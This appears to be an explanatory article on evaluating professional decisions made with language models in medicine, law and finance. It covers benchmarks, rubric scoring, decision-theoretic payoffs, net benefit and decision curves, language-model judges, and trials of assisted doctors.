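# Evaluating decisions made with language models in medicine, law and finance

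## What is evaluated when a professional decides with a language model

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to answer written requests in ordinary language. Doctors, judges, lawyers, lenders and financial advisers consult such models before deciding what to do about a patient, a case or an applicant. A doctor can describe a patient and receive a list of possible diagnoses. A judge can supply both sides' briefs and ask for a draft ruling. A loan officer can supply three years of accounts and ask for a credit memo, the document in which a bank sets out the reasons for and against a loan. If the person makes the final decision, it is an *assisted decision*. When researchers score the model's own answer to a case, with no person deciding, they are testing the *model alone*. Showing that assisted decisions are good requires separate evidence,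 even when the model alone scores high.

Professionals took advice from computers long before language models existed. A credit-scoring model or a heart attack risk calculator takes a fixed set of inputs and returns one number. Two people who enter the same facts get the same number. An evaluator with enough records can check whether about 10% of patients with a calculated risk of 10% went on to have a heart attack.

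It is harder to specify what language models are used for because, as *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists* puts it, they come without restriction to specific, well-defined tasks. *OpenEvidence* (Martyniuk and McNeil, 2026) describes a tool of the same name that many American clinicians use. The clinician types in a question or the details of a case and gets an answer with references to published research. Mint's *OpenEvidence becomes go-to AI assistant for nearly 65% of US doctors* reports that one physician wanted to know whether a patient's dangerously low potassium was a normal side effect of a medication, and another wanted to confirm that a suspected spinal fracture called for a CT scan rather than an X-ray.

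The wording of a professional's question can change the advice a language model gives about the same case. A doctor who asks "Is this a side effect of the drug?" is likely to get a yes or a no, while one who asks "What could explain this potassium level?" is likely to get a list of causes, perhaps including one the doctor had not thought of. The doctor can also add facts, object and ask again, so there may be no single output to score. Fixing the wording in advance makes a test more repeatable, but it removes one of the main ways the user affects the result.

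### The answer, the decision and the consequences

An evaluation can assess the model's answer, the decision a person makes with that answer at hand, or what then happens to the patient, litigant or borrower. Each requires different evidence.

A model's answers are the easiest thing to test. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions with an agreed scoring method, which researchers give to several models to compare them. Scoring requires a *reference standard*, the answer that counts as correct, such as a laboratory result or an expert panel's verdict. An open-ended answer can be correct in many different wordings, so graders usually use a *rubric*, a list of scored criteria such as whether the answer mentions the most dangerous diagnosis and recommends the right test.

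Even at this level, results can conflict. Exame's *OpenEvidence* (2026) describes a comparison, published in Nature Medicine in June 2026, of two specialised medical tools with three general-purpose models. The general-purpose models did better on all three test sets, which consisted of 500 medical knowledge questions, 500 items on agreement with clinical criteria and 100 real questions from doctors. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), by contrast, ratings for accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, completeness and verifiability favoured OpenEvidence over GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Differences in the questions, graders or model versions could each explain the conflict. The choice of grader alone can change a finding. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*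 (2026) used a language model to score answers from a rubric, and checked its scoring against another automated grader and against clinicians who did not know which version of the system had produced each answer. As its title indicates, the size of the safety gain depended on the grader.

Researchers need human participants to study decisions made with a language model. Many experiments give them *vignettes*, written cases that stand in for real patients or clients, so that every participant can face the same case and the researchers can settle the reference standard beforehand. In a *randomised trial*, chance determines which participants, patients or cases get the tool. With enough of them, the groups will be alike on average in skill, workload and everything else, so researchers can attribute a difference in decisions to the tool. Without randomisation, a difference between users and non-users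 may partly reflect who chooses to use the tool. In one randomised trial with vignettes, GPT-4 alone outscored the doctors who could consult it, which suggests that a model's good answers do not always lead to good decisions by its users.

No patient is treated in a vignette study, so evidence about consequences has to come from following real cases to see whether the patient recovered, a higher court reversed the ruling, or the borrower repaid. These outcomes are known late and have many causes besides the decision. They are also an imperfect guide to *decision quality*, which is how good the choice was given the information available and how serious each kind of error would be, whatever happened afterwards.

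### How success at one level can fail at the next

According to Realtid's *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA*, researchers at the Mayo Clinic found that OpenEvidence gave correct, evidence-based recommendations in five patient cases, but had a more limited effect on treatment decisions. If a doctor already plans to give the right drug, a correct answer doesn't change the decision. It may still save time or settle a doubt, but a study of decisions will show no improvement. Five cases are very few, and Avvenire's *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence* (2026) points out that the Mayo Clinic is an investor in the company. That is a reason to discount the favorable finding about accuracy more than the modest one about decisions.

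In a hypothetical legal case, a judge asks a model to summarise the precedents on a filing deadline, and the summary is accurate. The claimant's situation falls under an exception to the deadline, but the judge does not ask about exceptions and dismisses the claim. A grader would give the summary full marks even though the ruling is wrong.

An error in a model's answer does not reliably carry over into the professional's decision. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) recounts a federal judge's story of a law clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, had an AI tool write one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases in the tool's memo were fake, but they did no harm because the clerk had already done the work unaided. Elsewhere, checks failed to catch the errors. PYMNTS reports that two judges acknowledged in 2025 that their staff had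 used AI tools to help draft court orders that contained errors. Knowing only the tool's error rate, an evaluator could not have identified which of these chambers was at risk. The evaluator would also need to know when in the work the model was used and who checked its output.

A correct lending decision can still leave the applicant worse off. Suppose a shop applies for a $50,000 loan. The model drafts an accurate credit memo, and the loan officer rightly approves the loan. But the bank requires the officer to check every figure in the memo against the accounts, which adds four days, and by then the shop has borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate. A study that scored the officer's decisions against an expert panel would count this one as a success, even though the applicant would have been better off with a quicker officer and no memo.

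TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages do little for provider burnout* describes a Columbia University Irving Medical Center study of software that drafts replies to patients' messages. Replies went out 29.5% faster when clinicians used the tool, but overall response times rose by 8.6% after the hospital introduced it. An evaluator who looked only at the replies for which clinicians used the tool would have reported a clear success. Overall times rose partly because someone has to review each draft and perhaps correct it. Clinicians may also have used the drafts mainly for simple messages that they would have answered quickly anyway, in which case the 29.5% partly reflects their choice of messages.

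### What makes a decision high-stakes for measurement

In medicine, law and finance, a few serious errors can outweigh many small improvements. A tool may therefore be bad even if its average effect is good, for example if it saves each of a thousand doctors ten minutes but contributes to one avoidable death. The worst errors are also rare, so a study can easily be too small to include any.

Some errors are also more harmful than others. Suppose that tools A and B each lead doctors to the right decision for 95 of 100 patients with chest pain. In the other five cases, doctors using tool A give healthy people an unnecessary test, while doctors using tool B send home people with heart attacks. Any hospital would prefer tool A, though both score 95%. The harm also differs between a court detaining a harmless defendant and releasing a dangerous one, and between a bank refusing a sound borrower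 and lending to one who will default. A percentage of correct decisions counts every mistake equally, so an evaluation has to report each kind of error separately and assign it a weight.

Some errors are irreversible. An appeal can overturn a judgment for money, but nobody can give back the months a person spent in jail before the court corrected its mistake. Researchers cannot ethically let such errors accumulate in order to count them, which is one reason so much of the evidence comes from vignettes and records of past cases.

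Finally, a wrong decision usually harms someone other than the professional who made it. User satisfaction is therefore weak evidence of good decisions, since professionals can be pleased with a tool whose mistakes harm others and may never come to their notice. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports that by 2026 about 90% of the clinicians who used OpenEvidence in one month used it again in the next, up from about 70% in early 2024. This is good evidence that clinicians find the tool useful. Daniel Nadler, the company's founder, has also answered mixed evaluations by pointing to which tool doctors use and trust. Avvenire objects that popularity then becomes proof of itself. The objection is right, because patients do not choose the tool and the rate of return does not measure how they fared.

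### How many professionals use these tools

In December 2025, Jaitley and colleagues emailed a questionnaire to 502 American federal judges. They chose the judges at random within each type of court from a list of 1,738 active bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, and received 112 responses (22.3%). About 62% of respondents had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work, though only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Tools built for legal research were more popular than general chatbots.

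The survey has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, which covers only random sampling error and in effect assumes that the judges who replied resemble those who did not. Of the 112 judges who replied, 69 had used an AI tool. If none of the 390 who did not reply had ever used one, the share in the whole sample would be 14%; if all of them had, it would be 91%. Neither extreme is plausible, but judges interested in AI may well have been more willing to reply, or judges who use it less willing. Only six appeals judges took part, too few to support any conclusion about their courts. The survey also does not cover state judges, who make up most of the American judiciary.

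The wording of the questions also affected the result. Later in the questionnaire, 51% of judges ticked "I don't use AI in my work", including fifteen who had just reported using one of the listed tools. Of the 110 judges who answered the question about purposes, only two said they used AI to make decisions and five to inform them. Those numbers probably understate AI's influence on rulings. Thirty per cent of the judges used AI for legal research, and research determines which precedents a judge reads before ruling. Judges may also not know what their clerks do with AI.

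The figures for medicine are far larger and come from usage records. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* summarises a study that Vishal Patel, Anupam Jena and colleagues published in JAMA on 15 October 2026. They examined the questions that American physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants asked OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026. TechTarget reports that 952,008 clinicians, 556,200 of them physicians, asked about 271 million questions. The number of monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265.

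The study included only users of one platform, OpenEvidence, so it cannot show what share of all clinicians use AI or what they type into other chatbots. The company claims to reach 65% of American doctors, but Exame notes that this is its own figure, not an independent measurement. OpenEvidence supplied the de-identified data and employs three of the co-authors, though it did not fund the research. Jeannot (2026), in *OpenEvidence*, adds that JAMA's publisher licenses content to the platform.

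The researchers used a language model to sort questions by purpose, so any mistakes it made affect the percentages. Arab48's *دراسة أميركية تكشف اتساع استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي بين الأطباء* (2026) reports that this analysis covered 38.8 million questions. Of physicians' questions, 51.9% concerned clinical decisions, including 33.1% about treatment and management and 13.9% about diagnosis. TechTarget presents the 51.9% as a share of physicians rather than of questions. The two shares can differ because one heavy user can contribute hundreds of questions.

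Many of the questions were outside the doctor's own specialty, from 35% among cancer and blood specialists to 88% among emergency physicians. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) observes that a consultation helps most when the question is outside the clinician's specialty, but that the clinician is then also least able to recognise a wrong answer. The usage records don't show which effect is larger, because they don't include whether the answers were correct or what happened to the patients. Jeannot points out that most published evaluations of the tools use diagnostic cases and questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, while doctors ask about treatment more than twice as often as diagnosis, and the reliability of answers about treatment remains largely unknown.

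## Why accuracy and decision quality can differ

Accuracy counts every mistake equally and does not account for how much the person could have known at the time. Either limitation can cause one group of doctors, lawyers or lenders to score higher than another group that makes better decisions. To identify when this happens, we need to define the parts of a decision more precisely.

### The parts of a decision problem

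*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) takes its definition of a decision problem from statistics and economics. A decision problem has an uncertain *state*, such as whether a patient is ill, and a set of *actions*, such as referring or not referring the patient to a specialist. Before choosing, the person sees a *signal*, meaning any information relevant to the state, which can include symptoms, test results or a language model's advice. A *payoff* assigns a number to each action in each state. The problem also includes a joint probability distribution over signals and states, which specifies how common the illness is and how often ill and healthy patients produce a given signal.

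The best decision follows from these parts. The person starts from the share of such patients who are ill, revises it in the light of the signal by Bayes' rule, and arrives at a probability q(θ) for each state θ. If S(a, θ) is the payoff of action a in state θ, then

expected payoff of a = sum over all states θ of q(θ) × S(a, θ)

and the rule is to choose the action for which this sum is highest.

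Hullman and colleagues give the example of a traveller deciding whether to book a flight that may be late. Booking earns $0.50 if the flight is on time and loses $1 if it is late. Not booking loses $0.50 if the flight is on time and earns $0.80 if it is late. If the probability of a delay is q, booking is worth 0.5 − 1.5q on average and not booking is worth −0.5 + 1.3q. The two are equal when q is 1/2.8, or about 36%. A traveller who puts the chance of a delay at 40% should therefore not book, even though the flight will probably be on time and booking would then be the better choice.

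The same reasoning gives a threshold for any choice between acting and leaving things alone. Let p be the probability that a patient is ill. Let B be how much better it is to refer an ill patient than to miss one, and L how much worse it is to refer a healthy patient than to leave that patient alone. Referral has the higher expected payoff when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × L, which rearranges to

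p > L / (L + B).

*Decision curve analysis revisited* derives this threshold for the decision to treat a disease. If a missed case is as harmful as nine needless referrals, B is 9, L is 1 and the threshold is 10%. A doctor is therefore right to refer everyone with a 15% chance of illness, even though 85% of those referrals will turn out to be needless.

### What an experiment must tell its participants

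Researchers often want to conclude that people used a tool badly, not just that they made errors with it. Hullman and colleagues argue that an experiment can support this conclusion only if it gave participants enough information for a perfectly rational person to work out the best action. Participants must know the possible states, the available actions and the payoffs, and have a way to work out the probability of each state from the signal they see. The researchers must then score the answers using the payoffs they announced.

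The paper shows how easily a reasonable-looking study can fail this test. In a hypothetical study, participants see the details of 20 flights with a model's prediction for each. They start with $10 and lose $0.50 for each late flight they book and each punctual flight they turn down. They know that the model is right 80% of the time, but nobody tells them how often flights are late. They also see a confidence figure, but its description is too vague to make up for the missing rate. Participants who get explanations of the predictions follow wrong advice more often than those who don't, and the researchers conclude that explanations cause over-reliance.

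Whether a traveller should follow the model's advice depends on how often flights are late, as well as on the model's accuracy. Suppose the model is right about 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones, and it predicts a delay. If half of all flights are late, the chance of a delay is 80% and the traveller should follow the advice. If only one flight in ten is late, then out of 100 flights the model flags 8 of the 10 late ones and 18 of the 90 punctual ones. The chance of a delay is then 8 in 26, or 31%, and the traveller should book despite the warning. Participants who don't know this base rate have to guess it, and the researchers cannot tell whether a bad decision came from a bad guess or from misusing the advice.

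Hullman and colleagues applied their criterion to 46 recent studies of decisions made with AI. Of these, 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of the 39 (26%) gave participants a well-defined problem in at least one condition. The other 29 may still be right about how people behave, but they cannot rule out that participants were solving a different problem from the one the researchers intended.

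Once the problem is well defined, researchers can ask where the loss arises. A doctor may misjudge how common a disease is, miss a warning while skimming the model's long answer, or read the warning but barely change their estimate. A doctor may also reach a sensible estimate of 15% and still not refer the patient, although the threshold for referral is 10%. Better statistics might help with the first failure and a shorter answer with the second, but neither would help a doctor who has the right probability and acts on it wrongly. Misunderstanding the task can contribute to any of these failures.

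Working doctors never receive a table of payoffs, so giving them one makes an experiment less like practice. A study without stated payoffs can still describe what doctors do with a tool, and a hospital can judge the results by its own view of how serious each kind of error is. But the hospital should not infer that the doctors reasoned badly, since they may have weighed the errors differently. The same caution applies to claims of over-reliance, which some researchers define by the payoff a person loses.

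### Good decisions with bad results

A good decision can still end badly. Hullman and colleagues illustrate this with a weather forecast. Someone who takes an umbrella on a dry day has not made a mistake if the forecast justified it. Similarly, a doctor whose threshold for referral is a 10% chance of illness is right not to refer a patient with a 4% chance, even if that patient turns out to be ill. If the doctor referred 100 such patients, about 96 of the referrals would be needless. A 10% threshold implies that missing one ill patient is as bad as making nine needless referrals, so missing the other four is as bad as making 36. Referring none of the 100 is therefore much better than referring them all, even though about four ill patients are missed.

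People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five studies in which undergraduates read about medical decisions and monetary gambles and how each had turned out. The students rated the quality of the thinking, the competence of the decision maker, or their own willingness to let that person decide for them. They understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had, so the outcome should not have affected their ratings. They still gave better ratings when the outcome was good, an effect known as *outcome bias*.

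The first of those experiments had only 20 participants, each of whom judged cases with both good and bad results. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, preregistered a repeat with 692 people recruited online, each of whom judged only one kind of case. Outcomes again affected the ratings. Neither students nor online workers are expert graders, and an experienced panel might resist the effect better. Even so, a panel reviewing a doctor's reasoning or a lawyer's advice to settle can easily guard against it by judging the decision from the file as it stood that day, before learning how the case ended.

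Outcomes still matter for evaluation. Evaluators can count missed cases only after finding out which patients were ill, and luck tends to even out over many patients. Four missed cases among 100 low-risk patients are weak evidence that a doctor decided badly, but a group of doctors that misses ten more ill patients per thousand than a comparable group probably has a problem. Whether better results elsewhere make up for those missed cases depends on the payoffs.

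### An assisted group with higher accuracy and worse decisions

In a hypothetical comparison, doctors see 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill, and decide whom to refer, once unaided and once with a language model. Missing one ill patient is as bad as making nine needless referrals.

| | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients referred | 70 | 60 |
| Ill patients missed | 30 | 40 |
| Healthy patients referred | 90 | 36 |
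| Healthy patients not referred | 810 | 864 |
| Accuracy | 88.0% | 92.4% |
| Net benefit | 0.060 | 0.056 |

The assisted doctors are right about 44 more patients, so their accuracy is 4.4 percentage points higher. They avoid 54 needless referrals but miss ten more ill patients. If a miss is nine times as bad as a needless referral, the ten extra misses are as bad as 90 needless referrals, which is more than the 54 avoided, so the decisions are worse overall.

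Accuracy looks even less suitable when we also consider a policy of referring nobody. This policy would be right about all 900 healthy patients, so its accuracy would be 90%. That is higher than the accuracy of the unassisted doctors, who found 70 of the 100 ill patients.

The last row of the table uses a measure from Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, who wanted a way of evaluating diagnostic models that took clinical consequences into account. *Net benefit* is the share of patients who are correctly referred, minus the share who are needlessly referred multiplied by a weight:

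net benefit = (correct referrals / N) − (needless referrals / N) × w

N is the number of patients, here 1,000. The weight w is the odds at the threshold probability t, which is t / (1 − t). With a threshold of 10%, w is 0.1 / 0.9, or one ninth, so nine needless referrals cancel out one correct referral. The formula gives 0.070 − 0.090/9 = 0.060 for the unassisted doctors and 0.060 − 0.036/9 = 0.056 for the assisted doctors.

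Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare the net benefit calculation to working out a wine importer's profit, with w as the exchange rate between the currencies of the importer's costs and income. A net benefit of 0.060 is equivalent to finding 60 ill patients per thousand without referring any healthy ones. Using the model is therefore equivalent to the clinic finding four fewer ill patients per thousand.

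Which decisions are better depends on how harmful a missed case is relative to a needless referral. With the tool, there are ten more missed cases and 54 fewer needless referrals, so the two groups come out equal when one missed case is as harmful as 5.4 needless referrals, which corresponds to a threshold of 15.6%. The unassisted decisions are better if a missed case is more harmful than that, and the assisted ones are better if it is less harmful. Accuracy counts both errors equally, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. At that threshold, the gap in net benefit is 0.044, the same as the gap in accuracy.

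The totals do not show why the decisions got worse. Assisted doctors referred 96 patients instead of 160. The model may have misled them about who was ill, or it may only have made them more reluctant to refer. If they were only more reluctant, a reminder of the intended threshold might be enough. Researchers can separate these explanations by asking each doctor for a probability of illness as well as a decision. Hullman and colleagues recommend scoring such answers with a *proper scoring rule*, under which people do best by reporting what they believe.

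### Who sets the cost of an error

The obvious objection is that nobody knows the cost ratio. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a study of radiotherapy for breast cancer, states that in most applications the benefit of a correct decision and the loss from a false alarm are unknown and impossible to measure. *Decision curve analysis revisited* describes the ratio as subjective and likely to vary between clinicians and between patients. Vickers and colleagues contrast a man with school-age children, who wants any dangerous prostate cancer found early, with patients who dislike invasive procedures and would have a biopsy only if their risk were high.

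Clients differ in the same way. Suppose a claimant can settle for $60,000 or go to trial, where winning brings $150,000 and losing costs $10,000. On average, a trial brings more money than settling if the chance of winning is above about 44%. A large company can reasonably use that threshold. A claimant who would lose their home without the settlement needs a much higher chance of winning before a trial makes sense, so the same advice from a language model can be good for one client and bad for another.

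The objection is factually correct, but it is not a reason to prefer accuracy, which treats false positives and false negatives as equally bad. Few doctors would accept that. People making decisions also have to judge how bad each error is. As Vickers and colleagues point out, a doctor who has no idea whether a 40% risk is high or low cannot use the number to decide anything. Part of this judgment depends more on evidence than on preference. In their example, a drug lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. It is worth taking only if the patient's risk of a heart attack is at least 10%, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug lowered the risk by a fifth, the threshold would fall to 5%.

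Where people still genuinely disagree about the ratio, evaluators usually report net benefit over a range of ratios. A graph of these results is called a *decision curve*. It also shows the net benefit of acting on everyone and of acting on no one, since a tool that cannot beat both has little use. In the figures below for the invented clinic, referring nobody always has a net benefit of zero.

| Needless referrals that equal one missed case | Threshold | Unassisted | Assisted | Refer everyone |
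|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −0.020 | 0.024 | −0.800 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.040 | 0.048 | −0.200 |
| 5.4 | 15.6% | 0.053 | 0.053 | −0.067 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.060 | 0.056 | 0.000 |
| 19 | 5% | 0.065 | 0.058 | 0.053 |
| 49 | 2% | 0.068 | 0.059 | 0.082 |

If everyone concerned puts the ratio between 7 and 20, they can agree that the model made these decisions worse even if they disagree about the exact number. If reasonable views run from 3 to 10, there is no single verdict, and evaluators should state for whom the tool helps. At ratios above 27, the clinic would do better to refer everyone than to rely on either group of doctors.

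The range of thresholds to consider has to be chosen for the setting. For prostate biopsy, Vickers and colleagues consider thresholds only up to 20%, because they think it unreasonable for any patient or doctor to require a higher risk of cancer before agreeing to the procedure. Their example model beats the alternatives except at thresholds below 2% or 3%. Such low thresholds would be hard to justify for a painful procedure that can cause sepsis, but might be plausible for a skin biopsy. Agreeing on a range will be harder when the two kinds of error harm different people, as when a court weighs a defendant's liberty against the safety of others.

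The table also holds the doctors' decisions fixed. Doctors who considered a missed case 49 times as bad as a needless referral would refer more patients than these did, with or without the model. A decision curve for a statistical model allows for this because analysts can apply any threshold to the model's predicted probabilities. They cannot apply a new threshold to people's yes-or-no decisions, which is another reason to collect people's probability estimates.

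Finally, net benefit should reflect the burden of using the tool. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many patients one would be willing to give a perfect test to find one true case, and subtracting the reciprocal of that number from net benefit. If a clinic would be willing to consult the model about 500 patients to find one more who was ill, the deduction is 1/500, or 0.002. This reduces the assisted doctors' lead from 0.008 to 0.006 at a ratio of three to one, and puts them further behind at six to one, where they were already behind.

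### What a rubric score captures and misses

Net benefit suits decisions with two options and a known state, but much professional advice has neither. A lawyer who asks how to contest a tax assessment wants an argument, a list of steps and a warning about the risks, so graders use a rubric instead.

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), built for the company Scale AI, is one of the largest public collections of its kind. It contains 600 tasks in finance and 500 in law, written by 182 professionals from questions that they or their clients might ask. Each task has between 10 and 30 criteria, 19,356 in all, each weighted between −10 and 10. In one task, the user asks how to keep a bank's liquidity ratio above the legal minimum after a market shock without being forced to sell assets. An answer earns 10 points for the correct formula, 10 for at least three numerical early-warning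 signs, and 7 for explaining how to exchange weaker collateral for stronger.

A grader marks each criterion as met or not. An answer's score is the sum of the weights of the criteria it meets, including negative weights, divided by the sum of all positive weights. In late 2025 the best models scored 0.51 in finance (0.39 on the hardest tasks) and 0.50 in law (0.37 on the hardest tasks). Newer models have since replaced them.

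Such a rubric captures much that a single right-or-wrong mark would miss. The criteria in law cover whether the answer names the right law, applies it to the facts, respects deadlines and formal requirements, and is open about missing information. The rubric can therefore show that two models with similar total scores have different weaknesses. Akyürek and colleagues found that models often reached conclusions through incomplete or opaque reasoning, which matters to a professional who has to check the work. Separate experts reviewed the criteria and agreed with 93.9% of them.

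That agreement shows that the criteria describe a good answer. However, nobody in the study makes a decision, and higher-scoring answers may not always lead to better decisions, because the scoring formula lets points earned elsewhere offset a fatal omission. If a rubric has 50 positive points, ten of them for stating the deadline for filing a claim, an answer that omits only the deadline scores 0.80. An answer that states the deadline but leaves out 14 points' worth of background and alternative strategies scores 0.72. A client who relies on the higher-scoring answer may lose the claim, but a lawyer who already knows the deadline would find that answer more useful.

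The weights are also a poor substitute for payoffs. They measure how much a feature improves or worsens a response, and the scale stops at −10, so a single ruinous statement lowers the score no more than omitting one essential point. Experts labeled the PRBench tasks by the kind of decision and its economic consequences, but those labels do not affect the score. The score also does not reflect whether a recommendation to sue was sensible given the chance of winning, unless a criterion covers this. The same caution applies when trials use rubrics to grade what doctors write about a case.

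### Language models as judges

Grading thousands of criteria by hand is expensive, so researchers often use another language model as a *judge*. For PRBench, Akyürek and colleagues compared candidate judges with two experts on 101 tasks. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when graders agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.60 between the chosen judge, o4-mini, and the experts, compared with 0.59 between the experts themselves. A model can evidently apply a detailed rubric about as consistently as a second expert, although a kappa of 0.6 still leaves plenty of disagreement.

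It is riskier to ask a language model to judge directly whether a recommendation is appropriate. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (Atkinson, 2026) tested this with records of 800 Open University students. At four dates in a course, several systems chose between a call from a tutor, study material, a reminder, a lighter workload and no action. Atkinson compared each choice with a rule he had written, and had a language model score the recommendations for decision quality and usefulness.

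Of two systems built on GPT-4o, the one that made worse decisions got the higher score from the judge. The first system looked up relevant passages of text about the student. It matched the rule 65.4% of the time on average and scored 0.743 with the judge. The second, which could also query the student database, matched the rule 56.3% of the time and scored 0.818.

Atkinson's results do not support his stronger claim that the judge ranked the worst system highest. The top score, 0.918, went to a system that matched the rule between 88.0% and 99.8% of the time, at least as often as any other system the judge scored. When he rewrote the text-lookup system's instructions to discourage unnecessary contact, its judge score and its agreement with the rule both rose sharply.

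A less prominent comparison in the paper is more informative. Two of the systems used the same small program to choose the action, so their decisions were identical, but different language models wrote their explanations. The judge scored one system 0.849 and the other 0.918. Their decisions cannot explain any of this gap, which is almost as large as the one between the two GPT-4o systems.

The study is weak evidence for anything broader. It used one family of judges on one task, advising students, which is quite different from work in medicine, law or finance. The standard was the researcher's own rule, which uses each student's final result, and no adviser could have known that at the time. The rule also treats sending a reminder instead of having a tutor call as just as wrong as ignoring a failing student, so agreement with it, like accuracy, does not reflect how serious an error is. Atkinson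 founded and runs the company that develops the winning system.

Some of the paper's numbers also conflict. It reports that one GPT-4o system matched the rule for 89.8% of students on day 56, but also that the system recommended action for 43.6 percentage points more students than the rule did. The second figure would mean the system disagreed with the rule for at least 43.6% of students. The conflict may arise because the paper mixes results from more than one run. The reversal between the two GPT-4o systems appears in both sets of figures, so that finding is better supported than the rest.

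Before trusting a judge, an evaluator can check it for this fault by taking recommendations whose correct action is known and changing the action to a wrong one, while keeping the explanation equally fluent. If the score hardly falls, the judge is grading the writing, and the evaluator has to score the action separately.

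## Outcome measures in medicine

A study of doctors using a language model can measure how well the doctors answer written cases, what experts think of their notes on real patients, which tests and drugs they order, whether laboratory results support those orders, or whether the patients get better. The later measures in this list are closer to the patient's health. According to *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026), a change in a doctor's answers is easier to attribute to the model, while an outcome such as mortality is more meaningful but has many other causes.

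The people applying each measure can also make different errors. A grader may rate an answer highly because it is long, an expert may credit a doctor with care that was recorded in the notes but never given, and a statistician may mistake chance for an effect on patients.

### Rubric scores on written cases

*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4 improves *management*, or deciding what to test, what to treat and when to wait. The study recruited 92 physicians through three American medical centres and gave a random half GPT-4 alongside their usual reference works.

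Patient management often has no single right answer. A patient with a two-centimetre lump in the lung may need an immediate biopsy if they are unlikely to come back, or only repeated scans if they do not have long to live. For each of the five cases, which came from real patients, a panel of five experts therefore agreed on a rubric that gave points for every answer they considered reasonable. Participants received the facts in stages and could not change earlier answers.

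The doctors with GPT-4 earned 43.0% of the available points on average, compared with 35.7% for the others. After adjusting for differences between doctors and between cases, the gap was 6.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) of 2.7 to 10.2. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%. Doctors who had it spent about two minutes longer on each case than the others, who averaged eleven and a half minutes.

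Written cases let every participant face the same patient, so a fairly small trial can detect a difference. But participants can't examine or question the patient, and the rubric can reward a doctor for writing more. The rubric Goh and colleagues used had no penalty for wrong answers, so a doctor who listed four sensible steps and two dangerous ones could outscore a doctor who listed three sensible ones, although a cap on the points for each question limited this effect. Longer answers scored about 0.3 points higher per 100 characters. Adjusting for length reduced the GPT-4 group's lead to 3.7 points (0.7 to 6.7).

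Adjusting for length removes useful additions as well as padding, so the smaller figure isn't necessarily more accurate. If GPT-4 reminds a doctor to check a patient's kidneys before prescribing a drug, the reminder improves the answer but also lengthens it, and the adjustment removes that improvement.

One reviewer also rated how likely each response was to cause harm, without knowing which group had written it. Among responses written with GPT-4, 8.5% had a medium likelihood of harm and 4.2% a high one, compared with 11.4% and 2.9% of those written without it. The share that could cause severe harm or death was almost the same, at 7.7% with GPT-4 and 7.5% without. One person's ratings are weak evidence, but they do not suggest that the higher scores came with fewer of the worst errors. The rubric also has no pass mark, so the 6.5 points cannot be converted into a number of patients who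 would be better off.

Using actors as patients tests part of what written cases leave out, because the physician or model has to ask the questions. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) used actors to compare primary care physicians with AMIE, an experimental medical system from Google. Specialists rated AMIE's overall plan after the first visit as appropriate in 95% of 100 scenarios, and the physicians' plans in 72%. However, AMIE worked alone, so the study did not measure how well physicians make decisions with its help.

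### Expert review of real records

*A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of AMIE as an aid to general cardiologists, using the files of 107 consecutive patients at a Stanford centre for inherited heart disease. Two of nine cardiologists assessed each file, and one of the two, chosen at random, could also read AMIE's assessment and ask AMIE questions. A subspecialist then compared the two assessments without knowing which cardiologist had access to AMIE.

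The subspecialists preferred the assisted assessment for 50 patients and the unassisted one for 35, and called the other 22 a tie. They favoured the assisted cardiologists on management and further tests, but not clearly on diagnosis or on whether to refer the patient. They found clinically significant errors in 14 of the assisted assessments and 26 of the unassisted ones, and missing content in 19 of the assisted assessments and 40 of the unassisted ones.

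The published P value for the overall preference, 0.02, overstates the evidence. It comes from a test for two independent groups, but here each vote for one assessment is also a vote against the other. If the subspecialists had chosen by tossing a coin in the 85 cases without a tie, a split at least as uneven as 50 to 35 would occur about 13% of the time. The results for errors and omissions are more reliable, because O'Sullivan and colleagues analysed them with a test suited to paired data (P = 0.033 and 0.0021).

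Real files contain gaps and contradictions that people who write cases tend to remove. But the cardiologists took no history and did no physical examination, and nobody received treatment based on either assessment. Thoroughness can also sway the experts, who praised the assisted assessments for being comprehensive but flagged some for excessive detail and diagnostic overreach. O'Sullivan and colleagues accept that preferences cannot establish a benefit to patients.

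The cardiologists reported that AMIE had invented something clinically significant in 6.5% of cases, a figure that includes only the inventions they noticed. In one case, it described an abnormality of the heart muscle that was absent from the imaging report, and withdrew the claim when the cardiologist questioned it.

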